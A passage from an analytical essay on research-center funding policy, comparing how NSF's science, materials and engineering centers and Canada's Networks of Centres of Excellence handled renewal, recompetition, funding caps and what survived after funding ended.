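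NSF uses a gentler system for its Long-Term Ecological Research sites, where scientists have studied forests, lakes, grasslands and coasts since 1980. Each site comes up for renewal every six years. Reviewers judge it on its own record and plans, without competing bids from newcomers. If its proposal is not good enough, NSF can put the site on probation, with funding for a short period and a chance to submit a better proposal. A site that fails again loses its support.

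Probation suits work whose value depends on continuity, because one badly written proposal cannot end a record that took decades to build. But under probation, existing sites do not compete with newcomers, who must wait for a site to close or for NSF to find extra money. Probation is therefore closer to the merit review that Canada's network directors wanted than to open competition.

### How much notice a loser gets

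The first Science and Technology Centers received overlapping awards, which combined frequent funding decisions with long periods of assured funding. The table follows a center that passed both reviews, with each year starting in February, when awards began.

| Time | What happened | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | First award began | 5 years |
| July of year 3 | First renewal proposal due | 2 years 7 months |
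| End of year 3 | Second award replaced the first | 2 years, then 5 |
| July of year 6 | Second renewal proposal due | 2 years 7 months |
| End of year 6 | Third award replaced the second | 2 years, then 5 |
| End of year 9 | Taper began | 2 years |
| End of year 11 | Funding ended | None |

The runway never fell below two years until the final taper began. The minimum is the award length minus the time between decisions, here five years minus three.

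The arrangement had drawbacks. A center had to submit its first renewal proposal 29 months after it opened, and Rank found that new Canadian networks needed one or two years to get running, so reviewers might see only a year of real results. When NSF judged a center not good enough to renew, it still funded the center for two more years. Centers also complained of too many reviews. The 1996 panel thought the three-year cycle was right, but other bodies, including NSF's inspector general, were also reviewing the centers, and the centers' own advisory committees sometimes acted like review panels.

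Under the taper, a center that ran the full course would have received roughly 80 percent of its usual money in year 10 and 60 percent in year 11, so the taper cost NSF around 1.4 years of full funding. Funding still dropped from 60 percent to nothing at the end. A more recent taper is longer. In August 2026, NSF awarded $4.6 million over four years to a Penn State facility, founded in 2016, that grows crystals for outside researchers. The money supports the facility's move toward long-term sustainability while it continues to serve its users.

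The 1996 panel wanted to fit recompetition into this calendar. NSF would hold a competition every four years. A center would enter in the seventh year of a ten-year award and hear the result in the eighth. If it lost, it would wind down over two years while the winners built up. NSF would then pay for some outgoing and incoming centers at once, but the field would lose less time in the changeover.

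The Materials centers get much less notice. Reviews fall in the last two years of the six-year award, and National Research Council members found that losing centers received some phase-out money. In the 2026 competition, full proposals were due on 27 January and new awards were to start on 1 September. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Husker team earns elite NSF award* (2026) announced one of the wins on 30 July. A center that lost at the final stage would have had about a month before the new awards began, plus any phase-out money NSF gave it.

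Slow decisions can use up a funding runway that looks long enough on paper. The Science and Technology Centers' calendar allowed seven months between proposal and award. In 2026 one university official told the Association of American Universities (AAU) that the wait for the university's successful NSF proposals had reached 395 days, or 13 months. Under the old calendar, a 13-month wait would have cut the two-year minimum to 18 months. If the awards had run back to back, with proposals due seven months before the end, a center would have had no money for half a year.

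### What competition costs

The National Research Council counted more than 100 preliminary proposals in the last competition before its 2007 report, from which NSF added two centers while phasing out three. The committee admitted that this was a great deal of effort for so few awards, but took the number of applicants as a sign that the effort was worthwhile. That inference is mistaken, because a hundred universities may each be right to compete for an award worth millions and still, between them, spend more time than the competition is worth to science.

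NSF tries to limit the work by asking first for a short proposal of 14 to 17 pages. Only the universities it invites then write the full proposal of 41 or 51 pages. Unpaid scientists review the proposals. Existing centers face the same paperwork every six years, and the people who write it would usually otherwise be running the research.

The committee's more serious complaint was that constant competition and turnover among small centers discouraged the long-range risks on which materials research depends. It thought part of the funding had to be very stable. Yet researchers told the committee that they liked the centers because six years of support let them try ideas that might fail. Some compared this with individual grants, which typically ran for three years. Both opinions may be right, since six years is long compared with an individual grant but short for a university deciding whether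 to buy and staff an expensive instrument.

The instruments probably suffered more from smaller center budgets than from competition. Between 1993 and 1996 NSF more than doubled the number of centers, while the total budget rose by only 53 percent, from about $29 million to $44 million a year. The average center's budget fell from $2.9 million to $1.85 million, and by 2005 it had recovered only to $2 million. Allowing for the rise in university costs, the committee estimated that a center in 2005 could do about 40 percent of the work of a 1993 laboratory. NSF had made room for newcomers largely by giving each center less money. Closing more of the old laboratories would have kept the remaining ones at their former size, but NSF would have had to refuse groups that reviewers liked.

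### When the budget moves

A competition decides who gets a program's money, but someone else decides how much there is, and the 2026 round shows how much that matters. NSF at first expected to make 8 to 10 awards with $27 million. After receiving preliminary proposals, it changed this to 2 to 5 awards with $15 million. It eventually funded six centers at $18 million each over six years, according to its *Building the future, atom by atom*. Quantum Computing Report's *NSF Awards UC San Diego $18 Million MRSEC Grant* lists the winners as UC San Diego, Princeton, Harvard, Columbia, MIT and Nebraska–Lincoln. In an earlier round, NSF funded 11 centers with $200 million, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which is also about $18 million each.

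NSF did not announce which centers had lost. But the program has about 20 centers, and about half come up for renewal every three years, so roughly ten incumbents would have been due to compete for six places. Even if no newcomer had won, about four in ten would have lost, twice the usual rate. Universities that won in 2023 could not enter the 2026 competition, but their awards run until 2029. Two equally good centers could therefore have very different prospects because one started three years earlier.

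More cuts came while the final proposals were under review. On 18 June 2026 the head of a unit in NSF's mathematical and physical sciences directorate, which also houses the Materials centers, told program managers that their budget was down 30 percent from about $260 million the year before. The cut would reach "centers, facilities, and other initiatives" as well as ordinary grants, according to the memo that Mervis (2026) obtained for *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. Long notice is a promise about information as well as money, but the memo also told managers to withdraw award recommendations already in the queue and to tell researchers nothing, as van Deelen (2026) reported in *Eos*.

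Mervis's sources suspected that NSF was cutting these programs to pay for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative announced in May. NSF plans to give perhaps half a dozen independent teams up to $300 million each over six years to work on problems hard to pursue in ordinary university and company laboratories. It did not comment on the cuts. Zhang (2026) reported in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that by September the number of materials research grants was more than 40 percent below the 2021–2024 average. Zhang attributed the agency-wide fall mainly to the White House holding back $1 billion for a project called Grand Research Challenges.

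X-Labs may turn out well, but the Materials centers never competed against it, which is a problem for the theory of open competition. If the suspicion is right, officials moved the money from old groups to new ones, as a defender of sunset clauses might wish, but no reviewer compared the two.

The next budget may be much smaller. In NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the administration asked for $4.86 billion, including $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. Congress had approved $8.1 billion for the research directorates alone in 2026. In April the administration also abolished NSF's governing board, which had set the 10-year limit on centers. A cap would protect nobody from any of this, since a government can cut a center in its fourth year as easily as in its fourteenth. But recompetition depends more on the budget than a cap does, because the promise that good groups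 can stay if they keep winning holds only while there are enough places.

### The disagreement in one inequality

Suppose that a funder can support one group over the next $T$ years, and must choose between an existing group and a newcomer. The existing group would produce $v$ a year. The newcomer needs $s$ years to build up, during which it produces nothing, and then produces $w$ a year. If the funder closes the existing group, its salvage share $r$ stays productive elsewhere. Keeping the group yields $vT$. Replacing it yields $w(T-s)$ from the newcomer and $rvT$ from the people and equipment that moved. Continuing therefore wins if $vT > w(T-s) + rvT$, or

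$$\frac{v(1-r)}{w} > 1-\frac{s}{T}$$

If the period is ten years, a newcomer needs three years to build up, and nothing survives the closure, the threshold for $v/w$ is 0.7. The funder should then keep an existing group that is up to 30 percent less productive than its rival would become. If half of the group's capacity survives elsewhere, the threshold doubles to 1.4, and the existing group has to be 40 percent more productive than the newcomer would become to be worth keeping. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

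| Period and build-up time | Nothing salvaged | 30 percent salvaged | 50 percent salvaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 1 to build up | 0.90 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| 10 years, 3 to build up | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 20 years, 3 to build up | 0.85 | 1.21 | 1.70 |

The threshold is 1 when the salvage share equals the fraction of the period that the newcomer spends building up, as in the middle of the table. If reviewers rank groups by what each would produce when fully running, the 1996 panel's rule of "neither advantages nor penalties" is best only in this case. The existing group deserves a head start if closure would destroy nearly all of its capacity, and a handicap if most of that capacity would survive.

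The formula treats salvaged capacity as free, but someone must pay for it. A technician who moves to another laboratory is still productive, but that laboratory now pays the salary. If the money would otherwise have bought equally good work, the salvage adds nothing, and the threshold in the example goes back from 1.4 to 0.7. The right threshold is probably somewhere between the two, depending on how hard it would have been to hire someone as good. It is also easy to count the same people twice. If the newcomer hires the old group's staff, they may shorten the newcomer's build-up, but then they should not be counted again in $r$.

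Defenders of a fixed end date tend to believe that $v$ falls as a group ages and that $r$ is high because good scientists find other jobs. Saint-Vil's advice to form a new network assumed a high $r$ and a short $s$. Frise turned down the chance to rebuild AUTO21 because he thought $s$ was long. People who want to keep institutions that work usually think that $s$ is long and $r$ is low. Those who prefer open competition can accept any of these values, as long as $v/w$ varies a good deal from group to group and reviewers can tell which groups have a high ratio.

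The formula does not cover that last condition, which is what the argument about commitment concerns. An official might agree that some 14-year-old networks pass the test and still want a fixed date, because they think nobody who has worked with a network for a decade can estimate $v$ honestly. The Materials centers are some evidence against this, since reviewers there have turned down about one incumbent in five. The values of $s$, $r$ and $v/w$ are harder to get, and have to be estimated from what happened to groups that lost their funding and to the groups that replaced them.

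## What happens to centers when the money stops: the Engineering Research Centers

NSF tried four times to find out what had become of Engineering Research Centers it no longer funded. The fullest attempt is the January 2010 survey by Williams and Lewis, which covered all 33 centers that had graduated by then. Lynn Preston, who ran the program, commissioned it after too few directors answered an NSF colleague's questions in 2005. According to the Engineering Research Center Association's *Overall Program Management System*, she wanted James Williams to lead the study because he had managed a center at Carnegie Mellon University, and directors might speak more freely to a peer.

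Williams and Lewis sent a short online questionnaire to every center's director, and 26 replied. They sent a longer one to the 19 who had agreed to explain more, and 14 of those replied. Almost all the respondents were running their centers when surveyed, and two-thirds had also been in charge when their NSF funding ended.

They found 27 of the 33 centers (82 percent) still operating. By their count, 23 of the 27 had kept the features NSF cared about most. Those 23 still combined research, teaching and work with industry, focused on whole engineered systems, and put undergraduates as well as graduate students on cross-disciplinary teams.

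More than 80 percent of respondents reported a fall in funding after graduation, as did more than 70 percent of those whose centers had survived. The surviving centers had mean funding of about $6 million a year and a median of about $2 million. Without Mississippi State University's center, which had just under $50 million, the mean would be about $4 million. The centers that NSF was still funding in 2009 had an average of $7.6 million each, about 41 percent of it from NSF. A center that lost only NSF's share would have kept about $4.5 million. The median survivor had less than half of that, so other funders had probably cut back too. Some companies asked why NSF was abandoning the research if it was so good.

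Sixty-two percent of respondents had lost faculty, or 47 percent excluding closed centers. Changes in faculty numbers ranged from a loss of 80 percent to a gain of 400 percent. Directors and their core faculty also spent much more time looking for money and less on research and teaching.

Three-quarters of the directors thought NSF had been too optimistic about self-sufficiency. Yet 60 percent thought ten years was long enough for a center to establish itself and change how its university did engineering. They objected mainly to how suddenly the money stopped, although NSF had tapered it since 1994. At first, NSF cut funding in each of the last two years to about 80 percent of the year before. It later lowered that to 67 percent, which left a center with about 45 percent of its full funding in its final year.

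### What the centers stopped doing

NSF's money came with few restrictions, so centers had spent it on things nobody else would fund: long-term basic research, technicians and equipment upkeep, undergraduates in research teams, and outreach to schools. These activities were the most at risk when NSF funding ended. Sixty percent of centers eliminated the education director position. Most reported doing more short-term, applied projects as they came to depend on industry.

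The drift toward applied work may be smaller than it sounds, since only a few directors said their centers did less interdisciplinary basic research. But most centers had shrunk, and they probably could not have taken on more applied work with less money without giving up more than the directors reported. The directors were also judging their own centers on the quality NSF had prized most, so they may have understated the loss.

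More than 70 percent of centers reported more patents, licenses and other technology transfers after graduation. Williams and Lewis suggested that some of these came from basic research that NSF had funded years earlier. If so, part of the centers' later productivity depended on that earlier funding and would fall once they had used up the older ideas.

In a 2000 study for NSF, the research institute SRI International concluded that strong industrial support could work against a center's survival in its original form. Companies valued basic research but would rarely pay for it, and they funded specific projects without covering the shared equipment and staff behind them. They had also joined partly because their membership fees bought access to research that NSF was mostly paying for, so the same fee bought less once NSF left. A center with loyal industrial sponsors could therefore stay open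 but become a contract laboratory.

Industrial sponsors could also leave. A center for semiconductor manufacturing at North Carolina State University got most of its industrial support from a single sector. As silicon devices approached their physical limits, the companies' research consortia moved on to other materials and stopped funding large academic centers in the old field. The researchers tried but failed to win a large grant for work on molecular devices, and the center closed.

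The University of Minnesota's center shut two years after graduating from NSF funding, but its industrial members asked the university to bring it back. The university merged the center's faculty with a materials laboratory, and the combined program was still running in 2019. At Georgia Tech, a center for packaging computer chips grew from about 15 member companies at the end of NSF funding to about 65 after it put industry engineers on every project as mentors. It still operated on a smaller scale than it had before the funding ended.

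### Testing the survival rate

The 82 percent figure has a small error. Williams and Lewis write that six centers disbanded, but their list marks five as disbanded and one, MIT's first bioprocess center, as merged into its successor. The successor is among the 27 survivors, so MIT is counted as both a loss and a success. Treating the two centers as one raises the rate to 27 of 32, or 84 percent.

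The missing replies matter more. Judging by the number of replies from each founding year, all six closed centers answered, so the seven that did not reply were all centers that Williams and Lewis listed as active, without explaining how they knew. If all seven had closed, the survival rate would be 61 percent, but that is unlikely, because NSF had begun inviting former directors to its annual meetings and would probably have heard about the closures. The missing replies do weaken the claim that 23 centers kept their defining features. Only 20 surviving centers replied, so the 23 appears to be the rate among respondents (17 of 20, or 85 percent) applied to all 27.

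The centers counted as "still operating" also varied widely. Two had only one or two professors left, and four had become larger institutes, consortia or university departments. Directors themselves judged whether their centers had kept their character. In the 1990s the head of the University of Wisconsin's center misled NSF by overstating its industrial membership by nearly 50 percent, and received a three-month prison sentence. NSF money was at stake in that case but not in the survey, though directors still had reason to describe their centers as successes.

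The earlier studies were weaker on all these points.

| Study | Centers covered | When directors answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI, 1997 | 12 | Two had just graduated; ten were in the taper | The oldest centers had planned little; directors saw or expected smaller, more applied centers |
| SRI, 2000 | Those founded 1985–90 | Around graduation | Most were financially viable, but few seemed able to keep all their features |
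| NSF staff, 2005 | 16, of which 10 answered | Mostly four or more years after | Nine running, on $0.5 million to $25 million a year; one closed |
| Williams and Lewis, 2010 | 33, of which 26 answered | One to 14 years after | 27 running, with a median of about $2 million a year |

In *Research Center Sustainability and Survival*, Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues (2012) pointed out that SRI's 2000 study measured directors' expectations, because their funding was only just ending. They also assumed that centers that did not answer the 2005 survey had done considerably worse than those that did. All four studies found that centers became smaller, did more applied work and did less outreach, so those results are fairly reliable. The 2010 survey found that centers kept more of their features than SRI had found, partly because it counted only the main features, while SRI had asked about nearly all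 of them.

Counts of graduates also leave out centers that lost NSF support early. Mervis reported in *Ruckus Over NSF Grant Reversal* that NSF decided in March 1988 to withdraw support from two of the six original centers for "doing a poor job". According to the Engineering Research Center Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering*, NSF founded 21 centers between 1985 and 1990, cut three after their third-year reviews and ended a fourth because of malfeasance. Seventeen finished their terms, and 11 of those were running in 2010, or 65 percent of the graduates and 52 percent of the centers founded. The second figure is a minimum because a center can survive after losing NSF support. One that NSF cut after a failed review in 2006 shrank from three universities to one and was still doing well in 2018.

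All 16 younger centers on the 2010 list were running, but they had left NSF funding only between 2005 and 2008, so they may not have had time to fail. By 2019, 47 centers had graduated and 39 of them (83 percent) still existed. The number of closed centers had risen only from six to eight, although 14 more had graduated. If the association counted the way Williams and Lewis had, nearly all of the 16 younger centers had lasted at least 11 years without the program's money. This suggests that the early centers did worse not merely because they were older.

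A second NSF program, the Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers, provides a useful comparison. Companies pay annual fees, usually $30,000 to $50,000, to join a research consortium at a university and share the results. NSF contributes a small amount, averaging about $220,000 a year for a center with several universities. Lindsey McGowen, one of Gray's co-authors, interviewed people at all 70 centers whose NSF funding had ended by 2010. More than three-quarters had still been operating a year after the funding ended, and about two-thirds were operating when McGowen called, some of them 20 to 25 years after their funding ended.

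The cooperative centers' two-thirds survival rate is close to the 65 percent for the first Engineering Research Centers, but they faced a harder test. McGowen's 70 centers evidently included some that had dropped out before finishing their first award, since finishing it was one of the predictors of survival. The surviving cooperative centers also had about as many projects, members and students, and about as much income, as centers that NSF was still funding, whereas most Engineering Research Centers shrank.

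The most likely explanation is that the cooperative centers had never depended much on NSF. Their members paid most of the costs from the start, and NSF required at least $300,000 a year from industry. A founder that wants a group to outlast its support could likewise keep its own share small. But the Engineering Research Centers used NSF's large share for basic research and training that companies would not buy, and a small grant would have paid for much less of both.

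### The bet on a second award

In 1990 Preston noticed that most directors nearing the end of their funding expected to win another 11 years. They thought no newcomer's proposal could compete with a decade of results, and very few were preparing for anything else. By the association's count, 13 centers from the first four founding years could apply again, and ten did. Three won, all founded in 1985.

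NSF had allowed those three to propose continuing their existing programs. Two of them could not redirect their work, and only MIT completed a second ten years. NSF then tightened the rules and asked returning centers for a new vision. None of the class of 1986 won, mainly because most newcomers' proposals offered a way into emerging fields. Incumbents at NSF's Materials centers win about four times in five, so the poor record here reflects what NSF wanted from the program more than a general weakness of older groups. NSF saw its role as starting new fields, and its staff did not want to pay a center to "plow the same ground it had plowed".

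The centers that lost the NSF competition had spent time on proposals that they could have spent finding other funders. About half of the unsuccessful applicants also thought that losing had hurt their support from industry, and more than a third thought it had hurt their reputation.

Williams and Lewis suggested that this habit of reapplying might explain why all the closed centers came from the first four founding years. But the centers founded in 1986 also sought second awards and won none, and all five were running in 2010, which weakens that explanation. A second award did not guarantee survival either, since Purdue's center won one and later closed.

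In 2000, SRI proposed several ways to support centers after their NSF funding ended. NSF could let good centers compete for more funding without reinventing themselves, set up a separate fund for the best of them, or keep paying for the core research and infrastructure most at risk for as long as reviews justified it. The cheapest proposal was to let graduated centers keep using NSF's name. NSF rejected all of these, and its governing board held that no center could keep the name without the funding.

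### What the survivors had

The association's manual for center directors, *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies*, advises them to start planning no later than year 3 of the award. Another chapter advises asking the university for permanent money in years 4 to 6, while people are still excited about the center. But about half the centers in the 2010 survey began planning by year 6, and more than a third waited until the last two or three years. Better planning could help explain why the later centers lasted longer, since they had to submit a business plan for self-sufficiency at their sixth-year renewal. However, Williams and Lewis gave no separate figures for the centers that closed, so the survey cannot show how much an early start helped.

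Eight of the ten centers that seemed most successful had planned to continue as the same kind of center, compared with three of the eight that had struggled most. If strategy made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would still occur about one time in eleven. A center's prospects may also have shaped its strategy, since a director with no obvious source of money has more reason to plan on turning the center into something else.

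The evidence on university commitment is better because the association recorded what support 12 of the first 14 centers to graduate were getting from their universities or states around the time NSF funding ended. Four were getting, or had been promised, regular support, and all four were running in 2010, counting Minnesota's revived center. Eight were getting none, and four of those had closed. University money was therefore not essential to survival. Unlike Canada's networks, most of these early centers belonged to a single university that could decide to take them on. Across the whole survey, continuing centers reported university support worth $50,000 to $1 million a year.

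Universities could also break their promises of support. When the University of Colorado's center graduated in 1998, an agreement with NSF, backed by the university, let it keep the royalties from its inventions. The royalties were only about $30,000 a year at first, and the center spent them on student fellowships, seed money for new group projects, and matching funds for equipment and new professors' startup packages. By 2005 the royalties had passed $1 million a year, and the engineering dean canceled the agreement and claimed them for the college. NSF no longer had a grant it could withhold to put pressure on the university. The center eventually closed.

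The University of Maryland's center secured state support early, when the legislature granted it a permanent $600,000 a year around the time of its sixth-year renewal. When its short second award from NSF ran out, the university provost added $200,000 a year for about four years. The center, now the Institute for Systems Research, has continued for decades since its NSF funding ended, though the association's manual describes a shrinking staff and budget cuts that often fell harder on the institute than on ordinary departments.

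Degree programs survived better than most other things the centers started. The association calls new degrees, minors and certificates the main lasting effect of NSF's money on education at most universities with graduated centers. A degree needs teachers and brings in students every year, so the university has its own reason to keep it. Georgia Tech's packaging center paid for two courses in which students designed and built devices, then persuaded several departments to adopt the courses permanently before the NSF money ended. One center created an academic department, and its director found it hard to separate the two.

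Finally, it helped if a center's field was still changing. Seventy-two percent of the surviving centers said their field or industry had changed since graduation, and most of those thought the change had made the transition easier. The University of Florida's center for particle engineering moved into nanotechnology and biology in 2000, six years before its funding ended, and later won a state grant for medical and security sensors. It still operated on about $2 million a year, a third of its former budget.

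Mississippi State's center, which worked on computer simulation, broadened into vehicles, farming and satellite data as computing spread. It grew from about $17 million a year at graduation to just under $50 million, and from 245 people to 486, partly by giving up the structure NSF had designed. Its leaders decided that project grants could not sustain NSF's balance of research, teaching and outreach, so they split the center into a confederation of five centers.

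Williams and Lewis thought good leadership explained most of these advantages, but they could not isolate its effect and had limited information about the weaker centers. Gray and colleagues studied four cooperative centers that had failed. They found missing doctoral programs, little or no planning for the end of NSF funding, universities that withdrew support, and leaders who left without a prepared successor. Several of these problems often occurred together, with one making the next worse.

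Some of what a center had built survived its closure. The semiconductor center at North Carolina State had trained more than 210 graduate students, over 180 of whom went into industry. After it closed, its laboratories became a university facility for making very small devices and joined a national network that NSF supports. The faculty posts it had created remained, and its researchers had individual grants from NSF and the semiconductor industry. The university had kept the equipment and many of the people, but those people no longer worked as one team.

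## Canada's networks: what the 14-year rule ended and what survived it

Canada's Networks of Centres of Excellence (NCE) began as a four-year program. The government announced C$240 million for it in January 1988, and 238 groups sent letters of intent requesting about C$3 billion in total. After peer review the government funded 14 networks, and it soon added a fifteenth, on aging. Only five of the 15 reached the 14-year cap, though people have argued about that rule more than anything else in the program's later history. The table covers all 15, with dates from the program's anniversary magazine, *Excellence has no fixed address*.

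| NCE support ended | Network | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Aging; ocean production; molecular dynamics | Nothing |
| 1994 | Space research | Part of the work, inside the Canadian Space Agency |
| 1994 | Insect biotechnology | An annual conference and informal contacts |
| 1998 | Concrete | Three more years on other money |
| 1998 | Respiratory health | Commercialization only |
| 1998 | Neuroscience | Some research money, with a new purpose |
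| 2003 | Telecommunications | A new photonics network under one of its researchers |
| 2004 | Wood pulp | A body that coordinates research but does not fund it |
| 2005, at the cap | Microelectronics; bacterial diseases | Members' own research |
| 2005, at the cap | Protein engineering | An annual conference |
| 2005, at the cap | Robotics | 18 projects and a grant scheme for start-ups |
| 2005, at the cap | Genetics | A transition grant, then hoped-for income from spin-off companies |

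Consultants at the Impact Group followed up on the eight networks that had lost their funding by 1998, and Rank drew on their findings in 2002. Only the neuroscience network had found new money for research. Rank describes that network's new purpose first as training, then as commercialization. Industry and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), one of the three federal councils that ran the NCE program, funded the concrete network for an extra three years.

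Most of the eight were surprised, which is odd because the program had started with four years of funding and dropped a third of its networks at the first renewal. The directors of America's Engineering Research Centers made a similar mistake when they counted on a second award.

Scientists stayed in contact longest where they had actually worked together before the funding ended, and where the network's board and industrial partners cared about collaboration. An unknown number of members admitted that they had joined only for the money, without believing in networks, but had become "converts" and kept up their connections long after the network closed.

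In the telecommunications network's last months, its president, Birendra Prasada, encouraged and helped David Plant to apply to NSERC for a successor network on optical communications. Plant, a McGill researcher who had worked in the old network for ten years, won C$7 million for a group that was to link 14 professors at five universities. The wood-pulp network became an organization called PAPIER, which pays for writing research proposals and relies on other funders to pay for the research. Its biggest project in 2004 was a plan for paper that could detect spoiled food. Industry had promised C$2.5 million of the C$10 million cost, and PAPIER was asking NSERC for the rest.

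### Five networks at the cap

The five networks that reached the cap in 2005 had received a total of C$301.8 million, from C$36.2 million for microelectronics to C$74.9 million for robotics. Unlike earlier networks, they had known their closing date for years. Rank expected in 2002 that this would make their endings different, though nobody could yet tell how.

According to Research Money, the microelectronics network's board decided to close it after the NCE program turned down its proposal for a modified network and NSERC turned down another application. André Salama, the network's founder, continued his own research at the University of Toronto. About half of its 12 spin-off companies were still independent, and larger companies had absorbed the others but kept a presence in Canada. Salama regretted the loss of the network itself, a capability that he said "is going to disappear".

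The bacterial diseases network also closed, but some of its work moved almost intact. In 2003 the NCE program had started a network on foods and materials. Robert Hancock and Santosh Misra, both from the bacterial diseases network, joined it to develop short protein fragments that would protect crops from microbes. According to the Networks of Centres of Excellence *Annual Report 2004/2005*, they had applied for patents on two technologies after about a year. Hancock said the earlier network's research had sped up the work, but that the project was entirely new. This is close to the best outcome a closure can have, since the know-how survived and was applied to a new problem. The transfer depended on the same funder opening a network in a neighboring field two years before the old one shut.

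Steve Withers of the protein engineering network wanted to turn it into an international consortium on drugs against infectious diseases, and was talking to groups in Germany, France, Australia and Britain. Genome Canada, a national funder of genomics, had rejected an application from the network. The network also asked the NCE program for a transition grant, but the program's funding plan for the following years included such grants only for the genetics and robotics networks. According to the annual report, only the network's yearly conference on proteins was expected to continue, with more than 300 people due in Edmonton in 2006.

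Only the genetics network had a serious prospect of earning its own income. Its scientific director, Michael Hayden, expected its partnerships to sustain it until 2009. After that, he was counting on the network's stake in companies that had grown out of its research. If the stake paid off, he thought, the network could fund C$2.5 million of research a year, about 60 percent of its last annual NCE award, for another 15 years. His hope had some basis, since the Swiss drug company Novartis had agreed to put up to $200 million into one of the companies, Xenon Pharmaceuticals, for an obesity treatment.

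### The robotics network

The robotics network, the Institute for Robotics and Intelligent Systems, is the best documented of the five. Precarn, an Ottawa consortium of companies, research institutes and government partners, managed it. As the cap approached, Precarn asked the federal government for C$150 million over seven years to support university researchers and companies in a single network.

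The 2005 federal budget gave Precarn C$20 million over five years. According to Research Money's *New Precarn funding doesn’t allow for implementation of broader mandate* (2005), Precarn had managed C$50 million over the previous five years, including C$20 million in its own base funding and C$20 million that belonged to the robotics network. The government had therefore renewed Precarn's base funding in full but had not replaced the network's money. Precarn's president, Anthony Eyton, said it would have to stop funding university-led research, which had cost roughly C$4 million a year, and called this "a great shame". In its annual report, Precarn presented the same C$20 million as recognition of its success.

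The network closed after a transition year. According to the program's closing account, *IRIS*, the network had supported 156 core projects over its life, and 18 from its final phase were continuing with other funding. Its research had led to 37 start-ups, 28 of which were still in business in 2006. It had also supported more than 3,000 students and other staff, ten of whom had later led projects in the network.

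The network's Technology Gap Assistance Program outlived it by several years. The program had given 27 grants, worth C$1.2 million in all, to help researchers turn academic results into products. Precarn kept it going and, according to headlines collected in Research Money's *Mentions*, funded 14 start-ups through it in November 2009. Precarn also launched funds for small businesses and for car-parts makers, and two new networks in 2006, one of them with York University. As a consortium with companies among its members, Precarn had more reason to keep a scheme that produced new products than to pay for 120 professors a year to do robotics research, which it could not afford without the NCE money.

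### What evaluators found in 2007

The program's next evaluation, Circum Network's *Evaluation of the Networks of Centres of Excellence Program* (2007), included case studies of eight networks, some past the 14-year cap and some approaching it. It concluded that the networks had given little thought to how they would continue, and that those past the cap seemed to be slowly disintegrating or turning into something much less active. It called "illusory" the idea that a network could remain a lively producer of research after the NCE money ended.

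Five years earlier, networks were still drawing up plans for self-sufficiency. The change most likely came because Rank had told the program to make clear that it did not require such plans, and by 2007 the networks had evidently stopped pretending that they could support themselves.

Circum Network acknowledged that there might be exceptions, such as the genetics network. But it was repeating Hayden's forecast from the 2004 anniversary magazine, made before the network's regular funding had ended. It took Salama's remark about the disappearing capability from the same magazine. The conclusion that self-sufficiency was illusory agrees with everything else known about the five capped networks, but it is based on less evidence of what happened after closure than the size of the evaluation suggests, because the evaluators' surveys of thousands of researchers and students were mostly about other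 things.

The evaluators also heard that the cap changed what networks did in their last years. At ISIS Canada, which developed sensors and new materials for bridges and other structures, interviewees worried that researchers doing fundamental work would feel left out at the end because the network focused so heavily on passing results to users. In a 2006 study that the evaluators quoted, Atkinson-Grosjean argued more broadly that the cap had turned the networks' energies to "profit and survival", and that this had spoiled some of the fun of the science.

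The cap was probably only part of the reason. The program's guidelines told networks to plan how to speed up the transfer of knowledge and technology in their final years, so a network that turned toward users near the end was also following the guidelines. The program had encouraged commercial work from the beginning. In the 2007 survey, NCE researchers reported more patents, licenses and new companies than researchers in other Canadian network programs, but no more effect on government policy or people's behavior.

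Self-sufficiency was also much less realistic in some fields than in others. The evaluators thought that a new version of the wood-pulp network or ISIS would have a better chance of supporting itself than the literacy or stroke networks, whose work has no customers. A uniform cap that assumes other funders will step in therefore hurts networks without customers most.

The evaluators wanted the program to set each network's funding period according to the quality of its research, how others used that research, and whether the problem that prompted the network still mattered. They thought the program already had the reviewers to do this. A network faced up to ten reviews over its life, and nearly two-thirds of the experts on recent review panels came from outside Canada. Ten of the first 15 networks had ended before the cap, which suggests the evaluators were right that reviewers were willing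 to stop funding. The program instead kept one limit for all networks.

### What the freed money paid for

The best argument for the cap was that it made room for new networks. The next table lists each group of new networks with the closures or budget increases closest to it in time. The dates rule out many explanations of where the money came from, but they alone cannot prove which one is right.

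| Program announced | New networks | What had made room |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | Five networks had ended in 1994 |
| 1998–99 | 4 | Three networks ended in 1998 |
| 2000–01 | 7 | The government had added C$30 million a year in 1999 |
| 2003 | 2 | Four networks ended between 2002 and 2004 |
| 2004 | 1 | Five networks were about to reach the cap |

Seventeen new networks therefore started before any network had reached the cap. Budget growth probably paid for seven of them, and networks that ended early made room for most of the rest.

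The five capped networks received C$17.7 million in 2004–05, their last full year. In November 2004 the government announced C$90 million over four years, or C$22.5 million a year, for a new allergy network, AllerGen, and for second terms at four existing networks. Those four had been getting a total of C$12.0 million a year, so the increase was about C$10.5 million a year, roughly 60 percent of what the capped networks had been getting. Even if AllerGen had received as much as the program's best-funded network, about half of the increase would have gone to the four existing networks. The program also started a network on mad cow disease at the government's request, with C$5 million for 2006. The cap probably had nothing to do with this, because the program's budget rose by exactly C$5 million at about that time. Five smaller networks followed in 2006, with money for meetings and coordination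 but none for research.

The first caps thus freed money for one full-sized new network, larger budgets for networks already halfway through their terms, and perhaps the five small ones. That was less renewal than the rule's defenders had promised, although many groups wanted places. In AllerGen's competition, 31 groups sent letters of intent, the program invited five to submit full applications, and only AllerGen won. Its scientific director, Judah Denburg, had spent three years bringing together more than 100 researchers from 20 universities and other institutions. Some of the 30 losing groups might also have done well.

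Networks that reached the 14-year limit later may have left more room for new ones. The arthritis and stroke networks reached the end of their funding in 2014, and BioCanRx, a network for cancer immunotherapy, began in 2015.

### Exceptions, then the end of the program

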